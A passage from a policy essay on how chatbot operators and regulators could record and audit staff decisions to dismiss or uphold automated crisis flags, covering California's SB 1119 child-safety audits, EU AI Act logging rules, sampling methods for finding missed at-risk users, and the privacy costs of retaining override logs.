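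California has since gone further for children. Its second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, passed in September 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Operators that admit children must have an outside auditor check their compliance by January 1, 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later, and every two years afterwards. The act contains two versions of the audit section. Another bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies, but both include these requirements.

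The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation from the law. This requirement is closer to a review of overrides than anything in the other state laws described here. An operator that dismissed flags on children without reading them might have to account for doing so, but only if the auditor judged that it breached the act. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

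The state's attorney general automatically receives only a summary of the findings and can obtain the full report "for cause". The summary must cover deviations, so it could itself give the attorney general cause to request the full report. The public gets a shorter summary. Earlier drafts, collected by CalMatters (2026), would have sent every report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report from 2028.

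Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, and this probably includes most specialist companion apps. Operators that keep children out are exempt altogether. The audits don't benefit an adult who tells a companion app about a relapse.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on logs cover high-risk systems, a category that leaves out most of the chatbots discussed here. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), the logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its release, and monitor its operation.

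Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping* notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the companies that use such a system in their work. Banks and insurers must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

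The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III or is part of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices.

| Chatbot | High-risk? | Logging duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant or companion app that discusses grief or betting | Not for that reason alone | Not applicable |
| Insurer's chatbot that explains how to claim | Not for that reason alone | Not applicable |
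| Chatbot that assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance | Yes, usually | December 2, 2027 |
| Chatbot that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes, usually | December 2, 2027 |
| Therapy chatbot that needs outside approval as a medical device | Yes | August 2, 2028 |

These dates replace earlier ones, which EU legislators postponed in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, partly because the bodies drafting the technical standards had missed their deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists the current timetable and reports that one of the overdue standards appeared in October 2026.

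Even a high-risk chatbot's logs might not show why someone overrode it. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard its output, but the logging articles do not require them to record their reasons. If the insurer's reviewer worked in separate case-management software, the automatic log might end with the flag. Bauer Group's draft guide lists the people involved in human oversight among the minimum contents of a log. That would be useful, but the Act applies this list only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

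### What regulators could learn from the records

A regulator with override records could start with dismissal rates, as long as it knew what rate to expect. In the earlier calculation, only 12% of flags were correct, so careful reviewers should dismiss about 88% of them, even though that rate would look alarming in a newspaper. If staff dismissed only 20%, they would probably be escalating thousands of people who were in no danger. Comparing reviewers who handle similar cases is more informative. If one dismisses 85% of gambling flags and a colleague on the same shift dismisses 99%, somebody should read a sample of both reviewers' decisions.

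Review times can show that nobody read the conversation. A 600-word chat takes nearly two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If a company made half of its decisions on chats of that length in under 20 seconds, its claim to have human review would be false, whatever reasons its staff recorded. A long review time proves much less, because the reviewer may have been away from the screen.

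Auditors looking for missed danger can find it with the least effort among dismissed flags. If reviewers correctly dismissed all 9,985 false flags but wrongly dismissed 5% of the 1,350 correct ones, or about 68 people, roughly one dismissal in 150 would be a mistake. An auditor who read 1,000 dismissals would expect to find about seven mistakes. Among users whom the software never flagged, only about one in 6,600 is at risk. Without a record of overrides, the auditor could not identify the dismissed cases and would have to search a much larger group.

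The unflagged conversations still need checking, but a random sample can mislead. With 150 missed people among 988,665 users, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about 1.5 missed people on average and would have about a 22% chance of including none. If it included none, the operator could truthfully report that clinicians had read 10,000 users' conversations and found no missed cases, even though 150 people had been missed.

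The targeted sampling proposed earlier would take far less work than random sampling. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged users scored just below the threshold, and this group includes 90 of the 150 missed people. To find about 20 missed cases, clinicians would need to read the chats of about 4,400 people from the group, which would take 370 hours at five minutes per person. With random sampling, they would need to read the chats of about 132,000 people, which would take 11,000 hours.

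The remaining 60 people scored low, perhaps because they only hinted at the danger, and this method would rarely find them. If clinicians read the chats of 5,000 low-scoring users and found nobody at risk, the true number among all low-scoring users could still be as high as 580. A different model could rescan the low-scoring chats, and clinicians could then read those on which the two models disagree. Complaints and hospital cases would reveal others. A regulator should ask for all of these checks and choose the samples itself.

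### Rubber stamps and defensive logs

Reviewers may accept whatever the software suggests. A reviewer who upholds every flag leaves no overrides to examine, and one who dismisses every flag will be right 88% of the time. Neither is exercising judgement, and the override rate alone would not reliably distinguish the one who dismisses every flag from a careful colleague who had a run of false alarms.

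Operators can check whether a reviewer is dismissing every case by adding cases with known answers to the queue. If 20 of the cases a reviewer sees in a month are old, confirmed emergencies with the personal details changed, someone who dismisses everything will miss all 20. Airport security companies test staff similarly by projecting images of weapons into the scans of ordinary bags. The added cases must look real, though, and the simulated users in tests of crisis detection often did not look real.

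Operators may keep records mainly to protect themselves. A company that expects lawyers to read its log may tell staff to write "handled in line with policy" every time. It may also forbid overrides, since a reviewer who escalates a false alarm is easier to defend in court than one who dismissed a real emergency. Users would then get unnecessary calls and alerts. Or the company could raise the threshold for flags so that it has fewer awkward decisions to explain.

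A fixed list of reasons makes empty phrases harder to use, and the threshold log and samples of unflagged chats would show if the company had made its detector less sensitive. Penalties matter more than these measures, and regulators should fine a company heavily for missing or altered records but treat reviewers' honest mistakes much more leniently. Utah's safety-policy defence is a possible model because it rewards a supplier for following its own written policy. TechNet warned that private lawsuits would punish companies for trivial glitches, but under SB 243 only a person who suffers an actual injury can sue.

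We don't yet know whether writing down a reason improves anyone's judgement, but a simple experiment could test it. An operator could randomly assign half of its reviewers to give a reason for each decision and the other half to only click a button, then compare how many of the planted emergencies each group caught. If there was no difference, the records would still help investigators, but the operator could stop presenting them as a safeguard in themselves.

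### Breaches, subpoenas and court orders

The strongest argument against keeping these records is privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that duties to intervene in a crisis make operators more likely to keep chat logs and to draw sensitive conclusions about users. Such records may go against users' wishes and conflict with privacy law. An override log makes this worse because it gathers the most sensitive conversations in one place. Leaving out the customer's words helps only partly, because an entry such as "gambling 0.81" beside an account number is enough to embarrass the customer.

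A thief would find that log more useful than a random set of chats. In 2020 a blackmailer who had stolen patients' notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from individual patients. The insurer could reduce the danger by replacing the account number with a random code and keeping the key that links them on a separate system. Anyone who stole only the log would see that somebody had mentioned betting, but not who it was.

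That precaution offers little protection against a lawyer, who can ask a court to make the insurer use the key. For example, a spouse in a custody dispute might seek evidence of the customer's gambling. Courts can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. This could include conversations about illness that had been deleted by users with no part in the dispute. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

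A court can overrule any retention schedule, so the surest protection is to store less from the start. But an injured person may need those records. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults, according to ABC News. In such cases, override records could show whether staff saw warnings and dismissed them, and a company that deleted everything after a week would have nothing to hand over. The best compromise is probably to delete most conversations quickly and keep records of staff decisions for longer, without the text of the conversations.

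### Retention periods and access for auditors

EU and UK data protection law gives health information extra protection, and a flag for gambling addiction probably counts as health information. An operator needs a specific legal ground for keeping the flag, should collect no more than the purpose requires, and must delete it when that purpose ends. These duties still apply if the operator replaces the person's name with a code, as long as somebody holds the key linking the two. People can ask to see what a company holds about them, so the insurer's customer could learn that a reviewer dismissed the flag in 14 seconds.

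The periods in the right-hand column below are suggestions. They would have to yield to any law that sets a different one.

| Record | Existing duty | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly totals | California, Oregon and Washington require referral counts | Add flags, overrides by reason, and estimated misses |
| Override record without the user's words | None in the laws above | Two years, with the key stored separately |
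| An adult's flagged conversation | None in the state laws above | 90 days, or longer if the user complains or asks |
| A child's conversation showing a risk of self-harm | California: at least three years in certain cases, from July 2027 | The same, with the reviewer's decision attached |
| Logs of a high-risk system in the EU | At least six months, once the rules apply | Include human overrides |
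| Documents for child-safety audits | California: the chatbot's time in service plus five years | Statistics and policies, with as few transcripts as possible |

California's rule requires an operator to preserve a child's conversations if it has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or if it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. But an operator may respond to an imminent threat by connecting the child to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent. It then appears to have no duty to keep the conversation unless it later learns of serious harm. The rule also covers what the child and the chatbot wrote, but does not mention what the company's staff decided.

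The rule on audit documents could lead operators to keep too much. If an operator counted transcripts as documentation and the chatbot stayed in service for another six years, a 15-year-old's messages would remain on file until that person was 26. The act restricts what operators may do with children's data, and bans selling it, but those restrictions do little to protect children after a breach.

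Auditors need to read some conversations, or they will be checking only whether a company's forms are complete. California lets operators require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to copy material or take notes. Those limits make sense for a teenager's account of self-harm but are poorly suited to override rates and threshold changes. These figures identify nobody if the groups are large enough, and another expert should be able to recalculate them. Auditors should be free to take the figures away and publish them, but the conversations should stay on the premises.
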